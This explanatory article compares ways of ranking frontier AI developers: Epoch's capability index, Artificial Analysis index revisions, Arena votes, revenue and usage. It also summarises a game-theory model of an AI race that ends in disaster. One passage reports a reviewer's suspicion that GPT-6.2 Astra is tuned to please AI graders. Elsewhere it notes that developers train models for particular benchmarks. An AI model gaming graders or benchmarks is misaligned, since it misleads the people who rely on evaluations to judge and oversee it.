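# Measuring who leads frontier AI: benchmarks, arenas, revenue and adoption

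## What it means to lead the frontier

The frontier of artificial intelligence is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. A small number of developers, the companies and laboratories that train their own large AI models, compete to advance it. Investors, journalists and governments want to know which developer leads, and whether the United States leads China. They judge this by test scores, users' votes, revenue and usage figures, which often point to different developers.

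OpenAI's standing in November 2026 depended on the measure. Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the better one. In its general text ranking for 23–29 November, Google's models held the top three places, a Meta model came fourth and Anthropic's models filled the rest of the top ten, according to a copy on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had no model in the top ten, and it had none there two weeks earlier either (IT之家, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). Yet OpenAI had held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many tests, for about four fifths of the days between March 2023 and September 2026. On 19 November, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, matched Anthropic's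 Claude Fable on that index.

Both rankings can be right because they measure different things. Even within Arena, the leader that week depended on the task. Anthropic came first in front-end web development and in agent work (long tasks that a model carries out with tools), and OpenAI came first in making images.

### The developers and a few terms

Five American and three Chinese developers come up most often. OpenAI trains the GPT models, Anthropic trains Claude, and Google trains Gemini, mainly at its Google DeepMind laboratory. Meta, which owns Facebook, became known in AI for its Llama models and now trains the Muse series. Elon Musk's xAI, which some recent leaderboards list as SpaceXAI, trains Grok. In China, DeepSeek trains models that share its name, the e-commerce group Alibaba trains Qwen, and the Beijing company Moonshot trains Kimi.

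Model names often include a suffix such as "High" or "Max", which shows how much computation the model may use for reasoning before it answers. This setting can affect a model's rank. On Arena's agent ranking in late November, Claude Opus 5.5 came second at "Max" and eighth at "High".

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or faulty programs that a model must repair until they pass a test. An API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send requests to a model and receive answers. Developers usually charge for API access by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 per million tokens the model reads and $50 per million it writes.

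Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and run the model on their own machines without going through the developer. Most of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models in Epoch AI's catalogue are open-weight, while Alibaba publishes the weights of some Qwen models and sells access to others. OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b and Gemma), but they keep their strongest models behind an API.

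### Four things that "leading" can mean

The most literal way to lead the frontier is to have the most capable model. Analysts usually measure this with a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Two such indexes are the ECI and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of selected benchmarks that the firm Artificial Analysis runs and often revises. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, the model topped the Artificial Analysis index with 59 points, one ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). A one-point margin is weak evidence that Carbon leads, and according to the same article, Claude Opus 5.5 did better at programming, and models from xAI, Meta and Moonshot did better at office-style knowledge work.

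Users may prefer a model other than the one with the best scores. In *AI #197*, Zvi judged in early December that GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. He is one reviewer with his own habits, but such a gap is easy to explain, because benchmarks measure whether an answer is correct, while users also care whether it is readable, quick and to the point. Arena collects many judgements of this kind, and IT之家 warns above its tables that the rankings reflect users' subjective preference and are not an absolute test of ability.

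For investors, leading tends to mean earning the most. The usual measure is the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, most often one month's revenue times twelve. Revenue has an advantage over test scores and free votes because customers have to pay. But it also depends on prices, sales staff and old contracts, and it can fall even as models improve. On 26 October OpenAI released a mid-tier model, GPT-6.1 Terra, at half the price of its predecessor. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that on one of OpenAI's internal tests the error rate fell from 53.6% to 16.7% between the two models. Unless customers buy at least twice as many tokens, OpenAI earns less from the better model. Revenue is also harder to interpret for Google and Meta, because most of their income comes from advertising and an outsider can't easily tell how much of it their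 AI models bring in.

A developer can also lead by having the most-used models, measured by users, tokens or downloads. Chinese developers look much stronger by usage. In *United States vs China*, an investor's newsletter and not a strong source, Heffernan (2026) puts American models ahead on capability but notes that Chinese models often ranked highest by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many developers' models. He credits low prices and open weights. The prices in IT之家's tables make this plausible. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash costs $0.15 per million input tokens and Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8, so the same money buys more than fifty times as much input on DeepSeek's model. Because token counts don't reflect price, a developer can rank first by tokens and far lower by revenue, even if both are measured accurately.

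### A day or a period, in public or in private

Any of these leads can be measured on a single day or over a period of time. GPT-4 stayed on top of the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

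The seven-week figure overstates how often the leading developer changes, because it describes models and developers often replace their own. Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 lists 17 record-setting models after GPT-4, and eight of them were OpenAI models that took the record from another OpenAI model. OpenAI held the record from mid-April to mid-November 2025 with four successive models. A snapshot can mislead too, because it leaves out how long each developer has led. On the date of the table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record, but OpenAI had held it for most of the previous three and a half years.

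Rankings can also change quickly for reasons that have little to do with a steady advantage. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among developers, behind Moonshot and another Chinese company, Z.ai. Eight weeks later, Google ranked first with a new model. *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny, reports that Artificial Analysis had also overhauled the index one day before Google's launch, and that Chinese open-weight models dropped by tens of percent overnight.

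Some frontier models are not available to the public. Gemini 4 Carbon went first to selected companies that defend against cyberattacks, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*, so for a while Google led a capability index with a model that hardly anyone could try. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public while Anthropic held back a model called Mythos. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI policy, described GPT-5.5 as similar to Mythos, if slightly worse, at carrying out cyberattacks. The Pro version of GPT-5.5 then held the ECI record until June, while Mythos does not appear among Epoch's record-setters.

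A developer that withholds its best model for fear of misuse will drop in every ranking that covers only released models, and it will forgo the revenue and users that the model would have brought. This alone could explain part of any link between carelessness and a high rank, even if the careful developer had the stronger model internally.

### The claim that less cautious developers lead

The claim under test is that less cautious developers tend to lead. Much of its appeal comes from a simple game-theory model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes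 a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Suppose one team has capability 0.8 and takes precautions of 0.6, while another has capability 0.6 and takes precautions of 0.2. The second team is less capable but wins by 0.4 to 0.2 because it took fewer precautions, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

That is the intuition, but it isn't what the three authors derive. They suppose that each team picks the precautions that serve it best given what the others do (a Nash equilibrium). A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for the enmity between teams. Capabilities fall at random between 0 and some maximum *µ*. If each of *n* teams knows only its own capability, the equilibrium choice is

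*s* = *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1),

up to full precautions at 1. With two teams and *e* = 1 this is simply half of the team's capability. A team at 0.8 takes precautions of 0.4, a team at 0.4 takes precautions of 0.2, and the first wins by 0.4 to 0.2. So the most capable team wins, and it is also the most careful one. (Its AI still has a 60% chance of causing a disaster, so "careful" is relative.)

The intuition also fails under other assumptions about what teams know. When nobody knows any team's capability, all teams choose the same precautions, so the winner is no more reckless than the losers. When everyone knows every team's capability, the most capable team again wins. Its precautions equal its margin over the runner-up divided by *e*, so it takes almost none in a close race.

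In this model, the race lowers the general level of safety. When *µ* and *e* are both 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the modelled chance of disaster is two in three for two teams and five in six for five teams. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams were always safest when none of them knew any team's capability, including their own. This raises a concern about leaderboards, which publish information about capability.

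The conclusion that "the careless lead" follows only if developers also differ in how much they fear a disaster. The 2013 model gives every team the same preferences, and the paper mentions unequal enmity only as a possible refinement. If two developers are equally capable, the one that worries less will presumably cut more corners and pull ahead, provided that cutting corners saves time. A summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, says the model fits technologies that a team can develop faster by relaxing its precautions, and whose first developer takes a disproportionate share of the benefits. The first condition may not hold for some safety work, since training a model to follow instructions and not to overstep them also makes it easier to sell.

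The word "win" also doesn't fit the current situation, because in the race model a team wins once, by finishing first, and no team has finished yet. The closest observable equivalent is having the most capable model now, counting unreleased models. Revenue affects the race less directly, by paying for the computing power behind the next model. Popularity with arena voters seems to matter least.

Commentators sort developers by their reputation for care, but their judgements don't clearly support the claim. In July 2026, Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* counted Meta among companies "not normally known for good AI safety practices" and thought its new model might fall short of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, although it described Meta's safety testing that time as a pleasant surprise. An April issue, *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, described Chinese companies'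 safety standards as lax and put American models about seven months ahead. In both cases, the developers with the worse reputation were behind. By late November, however, Meta ranked above every Anthropic and OpenAI model in Arena's text ranking, which could support the opposite conclusion.

Reputation is too vague to use in a test. A test needs one ranking of developers by leadership and another by caution, covering the same developers at about the same time. Several outside bodies publish safety grades, which rate how carefully each developer handles risk. Leadership has at least the four meanings above, and each can be measured on a single day or over a period. With only eight or so developers, moving one from fourth place to first can change the result, so anyone testing the claim should choose a meaning of "lead" before looking at the grades.

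## How the Epoch Capabilities Index ranks developers

A single benchmark can't track the lead for long, because the best models usually score close to full marks on it within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, when it came out in March 2023. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model that Alibaba released in September 2024, scored 91%. Their GSM8K scores are almost equal, but GPT-4 scores almost six points higher on the ECI.

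A benchmark that is too hard doesn't separate the leaders either. GPT-4 and several weaker models each solved 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a mathematics competition for strong American school students. In August 2025, less than two and a half years after GPT-4, GPT-5 solved 91%, so the test was already nearly too easy.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, so it can compare models even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks. Some models were tested on both GSM8K and the mock AIME, and others on both the mock AIME and FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems on which GPT-5 scored 27%. Epoch uses these overlaps to estimate how much harder one benchmark is than another. LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from February 2023, scored 11% on GSM8K and wasn't tested on either of the harder benchmarks, but it still has a score of about 96 on the scale,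 compared with 150 for GPT-5.

An edition of the index covering models up to September 2025 used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that the index now also uses seven newly tracked benchmarks.

### From test scores to one number

The index uses a formula from item response theory, a statistical framework that education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* it reads

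expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability (its ECI score), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. If capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The expected score rises with capability.

The slope sets how quickly the expected score changes as capability rises. On a benchmark of difficulty 165, a model with an ECI score of 165 has an expected score of 50% whatever the slope. A model with an ECI score of 167 has an expected score of about 60% if the slope is 0.21 and about 54% if it is 0.08.

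Epoch AI estimates a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates close rivals better, but it saturates sooner.

Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together, from the benchmark scores alone. It makes no assumptions about how capability depends on a model's developer, release date or computing power. The method is Bayesian, meaning it starts from a range of possible values and gives more weight to those that would make the observed scores likely. For capability and difficulty, the starting range is wide and flat, so the scores almost entirely determine those estimates.

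Each model gets a distribution of plausible capability scores. The published ECI is the mean of that distribution, and the 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the statistical model is right, there is a 90% probability that the true value lies in this interval.

The fit also has to allow for noise, since a model can do better or worse on a benchmark than its general capability suggests. Epoch AI starts by assuming that scores on a typical benchmark scatter by about 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%. Near 50%, one ECI point corresponds to about 5 percentage points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and 2 percentage points on one with a slope of 0.08. A random deviation of 10 percentage points therefore looks like a difference of about two ECI points on the steeper benchmark and five on the shallower one. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces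 this error but doesn't remove it.

Unlike the Artificial Analysis index, the ECI has no hand-set weights. A benchmark counts more toward a model's rating if its scores rise sharply with capability and contain little noise, and if it is neither too easy nor too hard for that model.

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would not change its predictions. Neither would stretching the scale, provided the slopes shrank to match. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale at two points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI models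 can complete.

### Which models and results count

A model gets an ECI score only if at least four of its normalised benchmark results lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Results outside that range are weak evidence of how capable a model is, because one that scores 99% could be slightly or vastly more capable than the benchmark requires. Once a model qualifies, Epoch AI uses all of its results, including the extreme ones.

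The rule can delay scores for new frontier models, the ones that matter for judging who leads. Such a model might score above 90% on most older benchmarks, and outsiders may not have had a chance to run the newer ones. Unreleased systems are even harder to rank. One of Epoch AI's tables lists Google DeepMind's unreleased AI Co-Mathematician without an ECI, probably because too few usable results exist.

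The index uses results from Epoch AI's own benchmark runs, independent leaderboards, and developers' reports on their own models. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick the results that flatter them. Its own runs and the independent leaderboards reduce this bias because they include results whether they are good or bad.

Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI has no comparable remedy for this. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index overstates the capabilities of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models relative to those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

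Test settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In the edition with models up to September 2025, Epoch AI scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 separately with and without extended reasoning. It got 142.5 with reasoning and 138.1 without, a larger gap than the margin by which most record-setting models have beaten their predecessors. Its score on the mock AIME was 78% with reasoning and 36% without. Later tables give one ECI per model, whatever the setting.

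### How large a lead has to be

On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the index with 162.5 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.7, but their uncertainty intervals are far wider than this 0.8-point gap. The table lists each developer's best model in Epoch AI's data from that date. The last two columns show how many days each developer has held the record since GPT-4's release.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | 90% interval | Days with the record | Share of days |
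|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 208 | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 1,020 | 80.5% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 | 39 | 3.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | 0 | 0% |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 | 0 | 0% |
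| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 | 0 | 0% |

Anthropic's lead of 0.8 index points corresponds to at most about four percentage points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and less than two on one like WeirdML. The frontier has risen by about 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the lead equals about three weeks of progress, while the interval around Claude Fable 5's score covers more than five months of progress.

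Overlapping intervals don't mean that two models are tied. If the errors in the two scores were independent and roughly bell-shaped, there would be about a 61% chance that Claude Fable 5 is the more capable model. The same calculation gives about a 98% chance that Claude Fable 5 is more capable than Kimi K3, even though their intervals also overlap slightly.

The 61% is probably a little too low, because some of the error is common to both models. The anchors have no uncertainty by construction, and scores tend to become less certain further above them. GPT-5.1 scores almost the same as GPT-5, and its interval is 2.3 points wide, against 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. If the scale above GPT-5 is slightly too stretched or too compressed, the scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are off in the same direction, and their order stays the same. (The September intervals seem to come from refitting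 the index on resampled data, an older method than the Bayesian fit, so newer ones may differ.)

The index supports dividing the developers into two groups. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead. Together they had four models within a point and a half of the top score. The other six developers were at least four points behind GPT-5.5 Pro and within about two points of one another, which is too close to justify ranking Moonshot third and Meta eighth.

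Most past records were just as uncertain at the time. Of the 17 models that took the record after GPT-4, only OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024) and o1 (December 2024) had intervals entirely above the previous record holder's. Both were among the first reasoning models. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4, the long-standing record holder, by 0.3 points, and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by the same margin.

### Who has held the record

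The day counts in the table run from each record-setter's release to the release of the next one. (Epoch AI's table also marks records among non-reasoning models. After o1-mini, none of those was the best model overall.)

OpenAI held the record for the first 352 days with GPT-4. Anthropic took it with Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024 and kept it for 40 days, until a new version of GPT-4 Turbo came out. Anthropic led again for 84 days that summer with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google held the record twice, for 16 days with Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 and for 23 days with Gemini 3 Pro late that year. Anthropic took it again with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had held it for 84 days by the date of the table. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have never held it, and Epoch AI notes that every model at the ECI frontier since 2023 came from the United States.

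The Decoder counted 17 changes of lead, but only nine moved the record from one developer to another. In the September table, among completed leads that began after GPT-4's, the median length was 78 days for developers and 48 days for single models. All nine changes between developers involved OpenAI, which lost the record five times and regained it within twelve weeks after each of the first four losses.

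OpenAI's 80% does not depend on the versions it sells as "Pro". Five of its records belong to o3-pro and four GPT-5-series Pro models. Without them, each developer would have led for exactly the same number of days, because OpenAI's ordinary models would still have been ahead of everyone else's on those dates. Some of the margins would have been tiny, such as GPT-5.2's 0.25-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro.

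Anthropic's share is more fragile. Another 2026 edition of Epoch AI's table has GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, the reverse of the September order. The order differs because the joint fit changed, although the models did not. Epoch AI says this can happen when it adds new models and results, which alter the estimated difficulty of benchmarks that older models also took. If GPT-5.5 Pro had kept the record until 1 September, OpenAI's share would be 87% and Anthropic's 10%.

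xAI's count of zero days with the record also depends on a narrow margin. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and scored 0.6 points below the record-holder, o3-pro. Most of Grok 4's interval lies inside o3-pro's. If Grok 4 had scored slightly higher, xAI would have held the record for the 29 days until GPT-5 came out.

The September table doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2, which beat GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon on many benchmarks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On 19 November, Zvi reported that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable on the ECI, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was the clear leader.

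OpenAI's share of days holding the record since March 2023 depends little on who held it during the 79 days between the table and Zvi's report. The share is 82% if OpenAI held the record on all of those days and 76% if it held it on none.

### The objection that one number hides several abilities

The ECI gives each model a single capability score, and its formula assumes that this score explains the model's results on every benchmark. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, which is meant to measure broad ability rather than particular skills. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field.

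Anyone can test the assumption by converting each score into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Under the formula, log-odds rise linearly with capability on every benchmark. So if a model's log-odds are two thirds of the way between those of two other models on one benchmark, they should be about two thirds of the way between them on any other.

The results that Hindustan Times reports for Anthropic's launch break this rule. On FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56.3%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 69.9%. In log-odds, GPT-6 Astra is about two thirds of the way from the older Claude model to the newer one. On RoboDojo, where the model controls a simulated two-armed robot, the older Claude model scored 27.6% and the newer one 64.9%. Under the rule, GPT-6 Astra should have scored about 52%, but it scored 29.8%. Noise could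 explain part of the gap, and Anthropic had good reason to highlight a test on which its new model had improved so much. But robot control seems to be a skill that can improve largely independently of others.

Epoch AI found a second dimension in benchmark results, separate from general capability, and nicknamed it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models showed it most clearly. Those models were better at agent work than their general capability suggested, and worse at mathematics and at tasks with images. This doesn't change Anthropic's place in the general ranking, because the pattern is what remains after accounting for general capability. But customers should rank Anthropic higher than the ECI does if they want agents, and lower if they want mathematics.

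Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. They use the same scale as the general index, so a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in a field before it gives a score there. The mathematics and software indices use only benchmarks already in the general index, while the cybersecurity index adds many that aren't.

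Splitting the score can change the order near the top. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 had a general score of 159 when it came out in July 2026, two points behind Claude Fable 5. The two tied at 161 on software engineering alone. A buyer who only wanted a programming model could treat the cheaper Opus 5 as equal to Fable 5, Anthropic's flagship.

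The order is different again on CritPt, a physics benchmark. Claude Opus 5 did worse there than three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, whose general score in the September table is almost three points lower than Claude Opus 5's. A model's particular strengths can evidently outweigh a gap of two or three points in general capability. Neither result shows that the general index is wrong, since an average can be accurate while its parts differ.

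The choice of benchmarks can therefore affect who holds the record. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, which is sensible but leaves room for judgement. Adding several agent benchmarks would tend to help Anthropic, while adding mathematics benchmarks would tend to hurt it. The two leading developers were less than a point apart in September, so either change could reverse their order. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentioned a plan to let users who disagree with its selection define their own subset of benchmarks.

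## Why capability tests name different leaders

Artificial Analysis, unlike Epoch AI, sets the weights of its index by hand, and it used five different sets of tests between January and October 2026. Each change of tests changed the scores of existing models, and sometimes their ranking.

### Nine tests and their weights

Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, averages nine benchmarks. Artificial Analysis sorts them into four categories that count for a quarter each.

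| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce the documents for long business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office workflows across simulated apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source code well enough for a maintainer to accept it | 15% |
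| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical tasks by typing commands | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete research tasks by typing commands | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 | Solve hard physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions (10% for accuracy, 5% for not making things up) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 very hard knowledge and reasoning questions | 10% |

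The firm runs the tests itself, with the same prompts and settings for every model, but other companies wrote several of the tests, including GDP.pdf, from Surge AI, and FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes a coding agent. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), 60% of the weight in version 5 comes from tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train for.

Artificial Analysis has some ties to the industry it grades. On 1 September it disclosed that it had tested Claude Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before the release. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* notes that the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng has invested in the firm. Neither fact shows that the scores favour anyone.

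Artificial Analysis computes the index by multiplying each test score by its weight and adding the results. A ten-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is worth one index point. AA-Briefcase results are Elo ratings, which rise when a model wins head-to-head comparisons. The firm converts each rating to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a lead of 100 Elo points becomes five percentage points on the test and 0.75 points on the index.

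AI models do much of the grading. AA-Briefcase uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mixed to reduce any bias toward a judge's own model family. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have no model on the panel. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra is good at pleasing AI graders and warns that what a grader likes may not be what the user wanted.

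A weighted average doesn't adjust for how hard a test is, so if Artificial Analysis swaps an easy test for a hard one, every model's score drops. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 of the index came out in January 2026. An index score therefore means little without its version number. A fitted scale like the ECI gives the harder test a higher difficulty, and the models' scores stay roughly the same. Artificial Analysis has acknowledged the need for a steadier measure, and in October it launched a separate Progress Index that tracks models over time on one continuous scale.

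### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and called it the world's most intelligent model. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes scores on the Artificial Analysis index, then at version 4.1.1, that do not support this claim. Astra scored 61.2, about level with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9 and behind three Anthropic models, the best of which was Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7.

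One day later the firm moved to version 4.2, which put Astra second, four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. By 9 September version 4.3 was out, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put Astra and Fable 5.1 joint first with 53 points each. Astra itself had not changed, but in under a week it had made up almost five points on Fable 5.1 and gained almost six on its predecessor.

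| Index version | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (9 June) | 65 | – | – | – |
| 4.1 (June and July) | 60 | – | 59 | – |
| 4.1.1 (early September) | 62 | 66 | 61 | 61 |
| 4.3 (9 September) | 50 | 53 | 47 | 53 |

Claude Fable 5's scores show how little the absolute numbers mean. Artificial Analysis gave it 64.9 at launch. Its score was 60 when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.1 a week later, and had dropped to 50 by September.

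Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that no longer separated the leaders. All six models in OpenAI's table scored between 92% and 96% on those questions. Version 4.3 replaced Terminal-Bench with a harder edition and replaced τ³-Banking, a test of banking conversations, with AutomationBench-AA.

Part of the shift comes from two tests. Astra led Fable 5.1 by seven points on GDP.pdf when Artificial Analysis added it, and by seven on the new Terminal-Bench. Each test has a 10% weight, so together these leads are worth 1.4 index points. AA-Briefcase had the opposite effect, because Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 led on it.

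The new weights probably caused much of the remaining change. In version 4.1.1, two tests of agent work, GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking, together made up 34% of the index. Version 4.2 cut this to 15%. Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took only 24 turns per task on that test, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for the Claude models, so it may have been stopping too early.

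The comparison with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows the same pattern. Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 51%, down from Sol's 92%. In version 4.1.1, that improvement added 1.6 index points, but Astra led Sol by only 0.3, so it must have lost most of the gain elsewhere in the index. In version 4.3, the same improvement added two points, and a 19-point lead on the new Terminal-Bench added 1.9.

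The timing looks awkward because the change helped OpenAI's new flagship and came the day after its launch. Artificial Analysis says it had planned the changes for months and held them back to keep the index stable during big launches. Its stated reasons (saturated tests, more private questions) are good ones whichever developer they help. They justify replacing tests but don't settle whether agent work should count for 34% or 30% of the index, or which tests should measure it. Two careful people could choose different weights and disagree about whether Astra had caught up.

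Version 5, announced on 27 October, dropped GDPval-AA and gave 15% of the weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, on which Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 64.6% to 52.6% in OpenAI's own table. Astra scored 57 on version 5, one point behind the newer Claude Opus 5.5. A later listing by Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.1 a best score of 50, apparently also on version 5. If so, Astra went from almost five points behind Fable 5.1 to seven ahead in under two months.

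### The newest ranking

In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index with 65 points, PYMNTS reported. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above the original Astra, implying a score of 62. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. A day later, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which was slightly better than Carbon.

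These are version 5 scores, so Fable 5.2's 65 is not comparable with the 66 that Fable 5.1 reached on version 4.1.1. Even small patches matter at this level of precision. Carbon and Opus 5.5 each scored one point lower in late October, before version 5.0.1 regraded every model on the physics test, and the regrading may account for the whole difference.

### The harness

A model in a test works through a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and the choice of harness can change its score considerably. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments and leaves it to find out how they work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own settings. In a footnote, OpenAI says it changed two settings to match real-world use more closely, and not for this test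 in particular.

Both numbers are useful. The standard harness is the fairer basis for comparing developers, because everyone's model gets the same tools, while a customer who will use OpenAI's software anyway may care more about the higher one. It would be a mistake to set 99.9% beside the 30.2% that OpenAI's table gives for Claude Opus 5 and read the difference as a gap between two models, since some of it comes from the software. Astra leads Opus 5 either way, by more than 30 points under the standard harness. (Neither of Anthropic's Fable models has a score in that row. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the private questions.)

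A developer's own harness doesn't always raise its model's score. Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the plain harness of the Intelligence Index and 56% in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Artificial Analysis also runs a Coding Agent Index, which scores a model and coding tool as a pair. Astra in Codex and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code tied at 62 on that index, and Opus 5 scored 60.

### Effort and cost

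The index usually shows a model's score at its highest reasoning effort, which few people use for everyday work. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the original Astra's scores at all five effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Index score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 57 | 19.2 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 6.6 |
| Low | 43 | 3.1 |

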